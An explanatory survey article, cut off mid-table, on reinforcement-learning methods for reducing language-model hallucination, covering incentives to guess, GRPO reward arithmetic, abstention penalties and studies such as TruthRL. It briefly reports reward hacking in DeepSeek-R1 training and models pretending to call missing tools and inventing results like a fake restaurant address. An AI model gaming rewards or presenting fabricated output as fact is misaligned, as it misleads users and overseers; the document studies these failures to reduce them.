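# Reinforcement learning for reducing hallucination: training agents to admit uncertainty, cross-verify sources and resist sycophancy

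## Hallucination, reinforcement learning and the incentive to guess

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. One model placed the degree at Harvard in 2005 and another at MIT in 2007; Kalai had finished it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. The models could instead have abstained, which means declining to answer because of uncertainty, for example by replying "I don't know".

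Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring what it does and making the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it in the later stages of building a language model, usually to reward correct answers or answers that people like. Researchers have tried to reduce hallucination by also rewarding models for abstaining when their answer would have been wrong, stating accurate confidence, making claims that hold up when checked against sources, and keeping a correct answer when the user objects.

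The word "hallucination" has several meanings in the literature. Some authors distinguish statements that contradict the user's prompt from statements that contradict the outside world. DeepSeek-V3 made the first kind of error when it counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials. An earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defined a hallucination as any statement absent from the source documents. As *Innovation* (2026) notes, under this definition a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces something Wikipedia does not contain, even if it is true. The work on rewards mostly concerns false statements and claims unsupported by the model's sources.

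### How reinforcement learning follows pretraining

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. That text isn't labeled true or false, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research paper. The model learns only from examples of fluent writing and has to approximate the overall distribution of language from them. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning.

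In one step of reinforcement learning, roughly, the model receives a question and produces several complete attempts at it, called rollouts. Each rollout receives a score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make higher-scoring rollouts more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable, and the process repeats with new questions.

For questions with a known answer, a program or model called a verifier scores each response by checking whether it is right. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, had their model give its final answers to mathematics problems in a fixed format that a simple rule could check, and ran its code against test cases. With rewards for correctness and format alone, the model's accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For writing and open conversation, where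 no such rule exists, the team used reward models, separate models trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer.

A reward model measures how much an answer pleases, which is only loosely related to whether it is true, and it is also easier to exploit. Guo and colleagues did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. For the same reason, they used preference rewards in only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training.

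Much of the research on hallucination uses one particular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An algorithm of this type needs a baseline, some idea of what score to expect on a given question, so that it can tell a good rollout from a merely average one. The older standard method trained a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate that baseline. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same question and takes their average score instead. If the group has *G* rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

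$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A rollout above the mean has a positive advantage and training reinforces it; a rollout below the mean has a negative one and training discourages it. In the basic version every word of the rollout receives the same advantage. Two further terms limit how far a single update can move the model and hold it near a reference copy. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 rollouts, and Guo and colleagues used 16.

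Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at an obscure factual question. It abstains in three, guesses wrongly in twelve and guesses correctly by luck in one. A common reward, written out in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), is 1 if the verifier finds the answer equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. This correctness-only reward treats abstentions and wrong answers alike. The group mean is then 1/16 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the formula gives the lucky guess an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong guess or abstention −0.26. The advantages sum to +0.78 for the thirteen guesses and −0.78 for the three abstentions, so the update as a whole favours guessing.

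Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse for hard questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points to the effect: when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow. Had eight of the sixteen rollouts been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of exactly +1. The lone lucky guess gets almost four times that. If no guess hits, on the other hand, all sixteen rewards are 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question, including nothing about the value of abstaining. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as in *OR Else* (2026), to avoid dividing by zero.)

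### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

The best-known account of where hallucinations come from and why they persist is by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, three of whom worked at OpenAI. It appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and was revised for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The account has two halves, and the one about pretraining is a mathematical argument that some errors would appear even if the training text contained no falsehoods.

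It starts from a task that looks easier than writing, namely judging. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them. Any language model can serve as a sorter: call a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors), and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

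$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} \;-\; \frac{\text{number of valid statements}}{\text{number of possible errors}} \;-\; \delta$$

For a birthday the fraction in the middle is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and those statements' actual share of the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If it were large, scaling all those probabilities up or down together would improve the model's predictions, and training would already have made that change. So δ does little to lower the bound for a well-pretrained model. Where there is a pattern to learn, as there is in spelling but not in birthdays, sorting is easy and the bound allows a model to make few errors.

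"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a more concrete result for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A pretrained model's error rate on these facts should be at least about the share that are singletons, meaning facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning is based on Alan Turing's finding that, when you sample from a large collection, the share of the sample made up of items seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. A model that imitates its training text will often produce a birthday for a person who never appeared in that text, and it has no way of picking the right date.

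The full theorem subtracts correction terms that the 20% illustration leaves out. One of them, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, depends on the number of training examples *N*. With a billion examples it is half a percentage point. With a million it is almost 12 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, before subtracting δ. The rule of thumb therefore needs a large training set. It also assumes that facts are random and independent, and that each can be written in only one way.

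Rarity does not explain every hallucination either. Invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, even though books and articles are cited repeatedly and their titles should seldom be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from a poor fit between the model and the task, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They explain miscounted letters the same way, since models process text in chunks of several letters.

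None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. The paper describes a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system would imitate human text badly, with a large δ, but an assistant doesn't need to imitate the text it learned from. Post-training can move the model away from imitation and toward abstaining. The other half of the argument explains why it has not moved further.

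### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and a model has probability *p* of being right if it answers. Answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. A random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of being right, so a model that guesses on a thousand unknown birthdays can expect about three points, while one that abstains gets none. Kalai and colleagues state formally that abstaining is never the best response under any such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

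"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten prominent benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for an abstention. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, by the paper's reading of the rubric, an "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points as unhelpful, while a fair answer containing factual errors gets 5 or 6. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search turns up nothing.

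This argument about incentives concerns evaluation more than training. Developers choose among models, datasets and methods by their benchmark scores, and a technique that cuts hallucination by making a model abstain will lower its accuracy and so seem worse. The paper does not measure how strongly this has shaped actual models, which would be hard to do. In reinforcement learning, a reward based only on correctness favors guessing by the same arithmetic, but it acts on the model directly, at every update. Experiments have found that this kind of training suppresses abstention.

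### What accuracy hides

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model is o4-mini, and the newer is gpt-5-thinking-mini, the *GPT-5 System Card* label for the small version of the GPT-5 reasoning model. The last row of the table follows from the others.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
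| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong (wrong-answer rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly (guess rate) | 33% | 99% |

On a leaderboard that shows only accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points. It also gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

The table contains two measures of error, and testers differ in which one they call the "hallucination rate". The wrong-answer rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions asked. It corresponds to what a user experiences, but a model can lower it by knowing more. The guess rate divides the same wrong answers by the questions the model did not get right, which shows what the model does when it lacks the answer. Two models can have the same wrong-answer rate and very different guess rates. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest has a wrong-answer rate of 10%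 and a guess rate of 100%. A model that gets 10% right, abstains on 80% and errs on 10% has the same wrong-answer rate but a guess rate of 11%. Neither rate means much without the model's accuracy, because a model that always abstains gets zero, the best possible score, on both.

The newer model is not a model of caution, either. It attempted 48% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong.

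### A penalty that makes abstaining pay

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors. Choose a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is now

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − *t* turns the condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The term *pt* appears on both sides with the same sign and cancels, which leaves *p* > *t*. The model should answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

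At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1, so an error loses as many points as a correct answer earns. At *t* = 0.75 it is 3 (the preprint misprints this as 2), and at *t* = 0.9 it is 9. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence; a negative number means abstaining is better.

| Chance of being right | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
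| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Some exam boards have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers, as in India's JEE and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

A bonus for abstaining can create the same incentive, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error. These rewards are a shifted and rescaled version of the earlier ones, so the break-even point stays at *t*. Other schemes that reward abstention have their own break-even points. Under GRPO, the two versions are equivalent except for the effect of the small constant in the denominator, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or rescaling.

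Moving from two reward values to three does make a difference. In the earlier group of sixteen rollouts, with one lucky hit, twelve wrong guesses and three abstentions, a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess lowers the mean reward to −0.69. The lucky guess still has a positive advantage, about +2.9, but each abstention now has +1.2 and each wrong guess −0.5. Summed over the group, guessing receives −3.5 and abstaining +3.5, so training on these rollouts now favors abstaining instead of guessing.

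### Open rubrics

A penalty for wrong answers needs a confidence threshold, and no threshold is obviously right, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm while a made-up load limit for an elevator could kill someone. If the test does not state its penalty, a model also cannot adapt to it, and a model that often abstains and one that often guesses will each score better on some tests and worse on others.

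Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest an open rubric, in which the prompt states the penalty for an error or the credit for an abstention. Ordinary benchmark questions have a closed rubric, which leaves this out of the prompt. With an open rubric, one model can in principle be the best at every threshold, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. They want open-rubric versions of the tests that developers already care about, because they think one more specialised hallucination test will not outweigh dozens of leaderboards that reward guessing.

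In their rerun of the SimpleQA comparison, the models' ranking changed when the prompt stated the scoring rule. With a closed rubric, meaning no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. These figures differ somewhat from OpenAI's earlier ones, but the pattern is the same. When the prompt said that only correct answers counted and wrong ones carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Of those 62 percentage points, about 6 became correct answers and 56 became wrong ones. If its other answers stayed roughly the same, the model had been abstaining on questions it had less than a one-in-ten chance of getting right. Ordinary accuracy counted these well-placed abstentions as failures.

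The paper's main experiment was designed to find out which kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. With this technique, the model answers each question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it abstains. The experiment covered four leading models of early 2026, each run on SimpleQA with and without this check. Each cell in the table shows the result without the check, then with it. The wrong-answer rates were calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

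| | Closed: correct | Closed: wrong | Open, no penalty: score | Open, penalty 1: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under the closed rubric, the check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer going by accuracy would have rejected it. The check improved every score under the open rubrics.

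The no-penalty column is weaker evidence than the penalty column because it tests a different technique. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the check was replaced there with a prompt that asks the model to pick the better of its two answers, which would be expected to help on any accuracy test. The column shows that a model can use a second attempt sensibly in either situation once it knows the rules, but not that the same technique wins under both. Even with a penalty, a closed test that applied it without telling the model would have favoured the check too, since GPT-5's score on that basis rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The open rubric also shows that the model can respond to the penalty, as GPT-5 scored 0.18 even without the check once the prompt stated it.

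The paper acknowledges that open rubrics have a practical weakness, because users rarely tell a chatbot how sure they want it to be. The three categories of correct, wrong and abstained are also crude. They don't account for a hedged answer such as "probably 1912, but check", a biography with one error among thirty facts, or a question about phones where the user meant landlines.

The models also responded too little to the stated penalty. They abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. Yet at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, worse than a program that replies "I don't know" to everything. These models were told the rule and still answered far too often, which leaves training to build the penalty for errors into the reward itself.

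## What training for correct answers alone does to hallucination

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether rewarding only correct answers pushes models toward guessing. Some trained models and measured the change. Others compared released models, which takes fewer resources but is less conclusive because released models usually differ in training data and methods as well as rewards.

### Problems with no answer

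The most direct test uses questions to which every definite answer is wrong. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, started from about 40,000 competition maths problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of them so they could no longer be solved. o3-mini could delete a necessary condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, ask about an object the problem never mentions, or remove the question. It could leave a problem unchanged if no edit would look natural. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. The edited version omits where the list starts. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

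Two of the paper's authors checked a sample of the edits and judged 87% of o3-mini's edits to be valid, though their agreement was only moderate. About one in eight "unanswerable" problems was therefore flawed, but training still rewarded the model for abstaining on them.

The team trained four small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, using the older algorithm that estimates its baseline with a second model. The team told the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Training on solvable problems alone cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. In some cases the abstention rate fell by more than 80% in relative terms, though rates were low to begin with. On average, no model had abstained on more than about a fifth of the unanswerable questions before training. Afterwards, abstention rates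 were 2% or less in nine of the twelve combinations of model and test.

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Each cell below shows the result of training without these problems, then with them. The first two columns of results measure abstention on unanswerable questions, and the last two measure accuracy on solvable maths.

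| | Word problems: abstained | Factual questions: abstained | School maths: correct | 2023 competition: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

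The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. When they made up 50%, the average maths accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B dropped from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

The factual column is weak evidence for Song and colleagues' inference that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The factual test contains only unanswerable questions (one asks where all aliens are located), and all the answerable tests were maths. A model that said "I don't know" to everything except maths would have scored 100%. The remedy also leaves models an incentive to guess on problems that are solvable but too hard for them, because a wrong answer and an abstention both still earn 0. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a reward for explaining what an unanswerable question lacks.

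### Which stage of training lowers abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a project from Meta, gathers 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, unknown answers and facts that may have changed since training. It compares two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. They often invented missing context, and they sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models internally represent a problem as unsolvable but fail to abstain.

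The two reasoning models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, in this case reasoning written by a stronger model. Neither went through reinforcement learning, so the 24% figure does not measure its effect.

Tülu 3, an open model, provided a better test of reinforcement learning because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then training on human preferences mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues found this pattern in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

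Supervised fine-tuning also did harm. Before reinforcement learning began, it had already sharply reduced abstention on questions that lacked necessary context, perhaps because its examples included few such questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested the smaller Tülu 3 on 22,267 questions and found that confident errors rose from 0.28% to 1.16% during supervised fine-tuning.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six pairs of models. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions did worse, even when the prompt warned them that information might be missing. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their chain of thought to identify the missing information, but kept writing. Tsvilodub and colleagues then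 trained four small reasoning models on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable questions, using a GRPO reward that penalises reasoning past that point. Correct abstention rose by 14.7% on average, and the chains of thought became 44% shorter.

### Tools that do not exist

A model that can call tools, such as a weather service or a restaurant database, can hallucinate by inventing one. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 296 tools, in which each request needs a tool the model doesn't have. In one condition, the model has no tools, and the user asks for one by name. When asked to use a restaurant-address tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pretended to call it and reported the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the other condition, the model has a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both conditions,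 the model should admit that it lacks the necessary tool.

They then trained the same model with GRPO on synthetic tasks that reward successful tool use. One version had to reason before each call, while another called tools directly. The last two rows of the table show attempts to repair the reasoning version.

| | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
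| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, plus an instruction not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The preference training used pairs of responses to teach the model to admit when a tool was missing rather than invent a result, and to call the tool when it was present rather than decline. This removed much of the hallucination but lost about half of the gain in task reward, and the model still invented tools more often than before any reinforcement learning. General instruction-following hardly changed during the original training (from 62.4% to 59.8% on one standard test), so the model had not simply stopped obeying prompts.

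Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step, because the two trained versions otherwise had the same data, reward and settings. But the version with reasoning also learned far more from training, with its task reward rising by 0.23, against 0.06 for the other. Every training task came with the tools needed to solve it, so calling a tool was always correct. The reasoning version may have hallucinated more because it learned more thoroughly to always call a tool.

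GRPO training on school maths, with no tools in the data, also raised both hallucination rates, so practice at calling tools cannot be the whole cause. Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights, hallucinated more with it on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool. Reasoning while answering therefore seems to increase hallucination by itself, though by much less than the 55-point jump in the training experiment. Similarly, when Kirichenko and colleagues let one reasoning model think for longer in AbstentionBench, its accuracy improved while its abstention stayed flat or fell, depending on the dataset.

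### An explanation from the training gradient

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, looked for the cause in the mathematics of the training update. They first compared six pairs of released models on three hallucination tests, and the reasoning model did worse in every pair. For example, DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of the questions truthfully on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the other scores are hard to interpret. One small reasoning model got 11.6% on a test that asks which of two answers is correct, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

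Their theory concerns the gradient, the direction and size of the change that an update makes to the model. Suppose that a model trained with a correctness-only reward produces the correct answer with probability *p*. A sampled rollout then gives a useful gradient with probability *p* and none otherwise. Li and Ng show that the variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), and say that it is extremely high when *p* is small. Strictly, the variance itself shrinks as *p* approaches zero. What grows is the variance relative to the square of the average gradient:

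$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right once in a hundred. So on hard questions, training consists of long stretches without any signal and occasional large jumps.

From this they argue that the model must vary its output to find the rare correct answers, and that this variety produces more false statements. The proof assumes the need for exploration, so it does not show that training makes the output more varied. Their last theorem deals with a model that always gives the same wrong answer. Its reward is always 0, so its gradient is 0 and training does not correct the error. This is a better explanation of why a confident error can survive training than of why training would create new ones. None of the three theorems distinguishes abstention from a wrong answer, so they do not explain why a trained model says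 "I don't know" less often either.

One proposed remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), rewards factual reasoning as well as correct final answers. A verifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with relevant Wikipedia passages and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward for a rollout is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. Rollouts in a group can therefore have different rewards even when all their final answers are wrong, so the model can still learn from them.

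FSPO also varies the advantage within a rollout, whereas GRPO normally gives every word the same value. If a rollout has an advantage of +1.2, a contradicted sentence in it gets −1.2, so training discourages the false step while reinforcing the rest. In a below-average rollout, a supported sentence likewise gets a positive advantage.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with FSPO on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems. This raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4% and accuracy on school maths from 65.2% to 89.5%. In a more informative comparison, which used the same base model and data for each method, FSPO did better on both a hallucination test and a maths test than GRPO with a correctness-only reward. It also did better than GRPO with the sentence scores added but individual advantages unchanged.

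The method needs suitable evidence for its factual training questions, and *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) criticises this dependence on external knowledge. It also doesn't reliably score abstention above a wrong answer. For example, a wrong answer with four reasoning steps, three supported by the passages and one contradicted, scores (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A plain "I don't know", which the passages neither support nor contradict, scores 0.

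### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Results from some released models suggest the opposite. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the accuracy of reasoning models trained in different ways on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions. All four models that had supervised fine-tuning on reasoning followed by reinforcement learning beat their ordinary counterparts on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The three models trained by reinforcement learning alone all lost accuracy on TriviaQA, with one falling from 45.4% to 15.5%. Models with supervised fine-tuning alone lost between 0.4 and 9.6 points on average across the two tests.

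A possible reason is that the initial supervised stage teaches a model to reason in an orderly way before reinforcement learning begins. In one model trained by reinforcement learning alone, 15–18% of the wrong outputs kept repeating the same flawed idea, compared with about 6% in a model trained with both stages. Some of these outputs never reached an answer, so part of the lost accuracy comes from unfinished answers rather than false statements.

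The accuracy gains of the models with both stages also don't show that they hallucinate less, since they may just guess more. How DeepSeek-R1 compares with DeepSeek-V3 depends on the test. R1 was more accurate on SimpleQA (28.5% against 23.8%) in tests by Yao and colleagues, but less truthful in tests by Li and Ng and more likely to invent a missing tool (17.6% against 10.8%) in tests by Yin and colleagues.

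The four favourable pairs do not isolate the effect of training either. One compares Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, and another uses a related model because the actual starting model was never released. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did no training themselves and did not control for data or settings. They also report that models trained with only one of the two stages lose internal information about their own uncertainty, but nine of the ten supporting figures are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies. This looks like a copying error, so the result is best set aside.

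### Reward, data or reasoning

The training experiments show that reinforcement learning on solvable tasks and supervised fine-tuning on reasoning can each suppress abstention. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the reward. Song and colleagues used one reward rule throughout and changed only the questions, so their remedy works by including questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer. The Tülu 3 comparison separates the stages of training, but its last stage changed both the data and the reward. Li and Ng changed the reward while holding the data fixed, but they measured truthfulness and accuracy and did not report abstention.

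Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, examined 58 sources and found none showing that a single, specified change both improved reasoning and made the model less factually reliable under matched conditions. They think the evidence as a whole supports the idea that rewards favour answering. In their view, the decisive test would be to train copies of one model with randomly assigned rewards, keep everything else the same, repeat the runs, and count hallucinations and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. *TruthRL* (2025) did part of this by comparing binary with ternary rewards, and *TIAR* (2026) cites it as showing that binary rewards encourage guessing.

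## Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues' penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer leaves the reward for abstaining at 0. Some researchers instead fix the penalty and vary the reward for abstaining, so it helps to have a formula that covers both. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns *a* and a wrong answer earns −*c*. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* from answering. That is more than *a* when

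$$p > \frac{a + c}{1 + c}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even point. If an error earns −1, it simplifies to (1 + *a*)/2, so abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give break-even points of 25%, 50% and 75%. If abstaining earns 0, the break-even point is *c*/(1 + *c*). *TIAR* mentions a ternary scheme in which the user chooses a risk level *t* and an abstention earns 2*t* − 1. If an error earns −1, the break-even point is then *t*. A binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else has a break-even point of zero, like a correctness-only reward.

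### The break-even point inside a GRPO group

The group of rollouts provides an estimate of *p*, which GRPO itself never calculates. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, answering correctly once, abstaining three times and answering wrongly four times. The table compares a ternary reward of 1, 0 and −1 with the binary reward.

| | Rollouts | Ternary reward | Advantage | Binary reward | Advantage |
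|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +1.98 | 1 | +2.65 |
| Abstained | 3 | 0 | +0.54 | −1 | −0.38 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.38 |

The ternary rewards have a mean of −0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.70, so an abstention is above average.

Under the ternary reward, an abstention has a positive advantage only if wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its group. This is because an abstention scores 0, and the group mean is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by eight. With four correct answers and one wrong one, each abstention would have an advantage of −0.54. Subtracting the group mean is therefore enough to apply the 50% threshold. More generally, for any *a* and *c*, abstentions have a positive advantage when the correct share of the group's answers is below (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*).

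All this requires at least one abstention in the group. If all eight rollouts give answers, there are only two different rewards, and normalising them produces the same advantages whatever the penalty. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own training runs in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* A model that never says "I don't know" therefore cannot learn to do so from the penalty. It also learns nothing from a group in which every rollout abstains, which is part of why penalised training can end with a model that refuses everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines this outcome.

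Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how well the break-even rule predicts the outcome of a training run. In one experiment, a small Qwen model initially got 70.1% of its school-maths answers right, so by this rule it should end up abstaining if abstaining earns more than 70.1% of the reward for a correct answer. They ran similar tests on logic and code problems, where the guaranteed reward was for an unproved verdict instead of an abstention. Whenever the rule favoured real attempts, the model was still making them at the end of the run.

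Some runs that started just below the threshold also kept attempting answers, because *p* rose during training. To confirm this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. On one logic task just below the threshold, all four runs with the real checker recovered from an early drop, while all four with the lottery collapsed. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which they note would move the threshold.

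### Binary and ternary rewards on the same data

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards in *TruthRL*, a project from Meta and the University of Virginia. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions (NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). The prompt allowed the models to answer "I don't know", and a larger Llama model graded their answers against reference answers.

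The baselines included ordinary supervised training on the correct answers and a version of *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which trains a model on examples that express uncertainty. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, then the percentage it answered wrongly, averaged over the four test sets. The models abstained on the rest.

| | Llama, with retrieval | Llama, without | Qwen, with retrieval | Qwen, without |
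|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 / 54.1 | 32.1 / 53.1 | 38.6 / 46.5 | 22.7 / 61.4 |
| Supervised, answers only | 41.1 / 58.9 | 24.8 / 75.2 | 40.9 / 59.1 | 21.3 / 78.7 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 / 48.8 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 9.8 / 11.3 |
| Binary reward | 52.2 / 47.7 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 28.6 / 70.6 |
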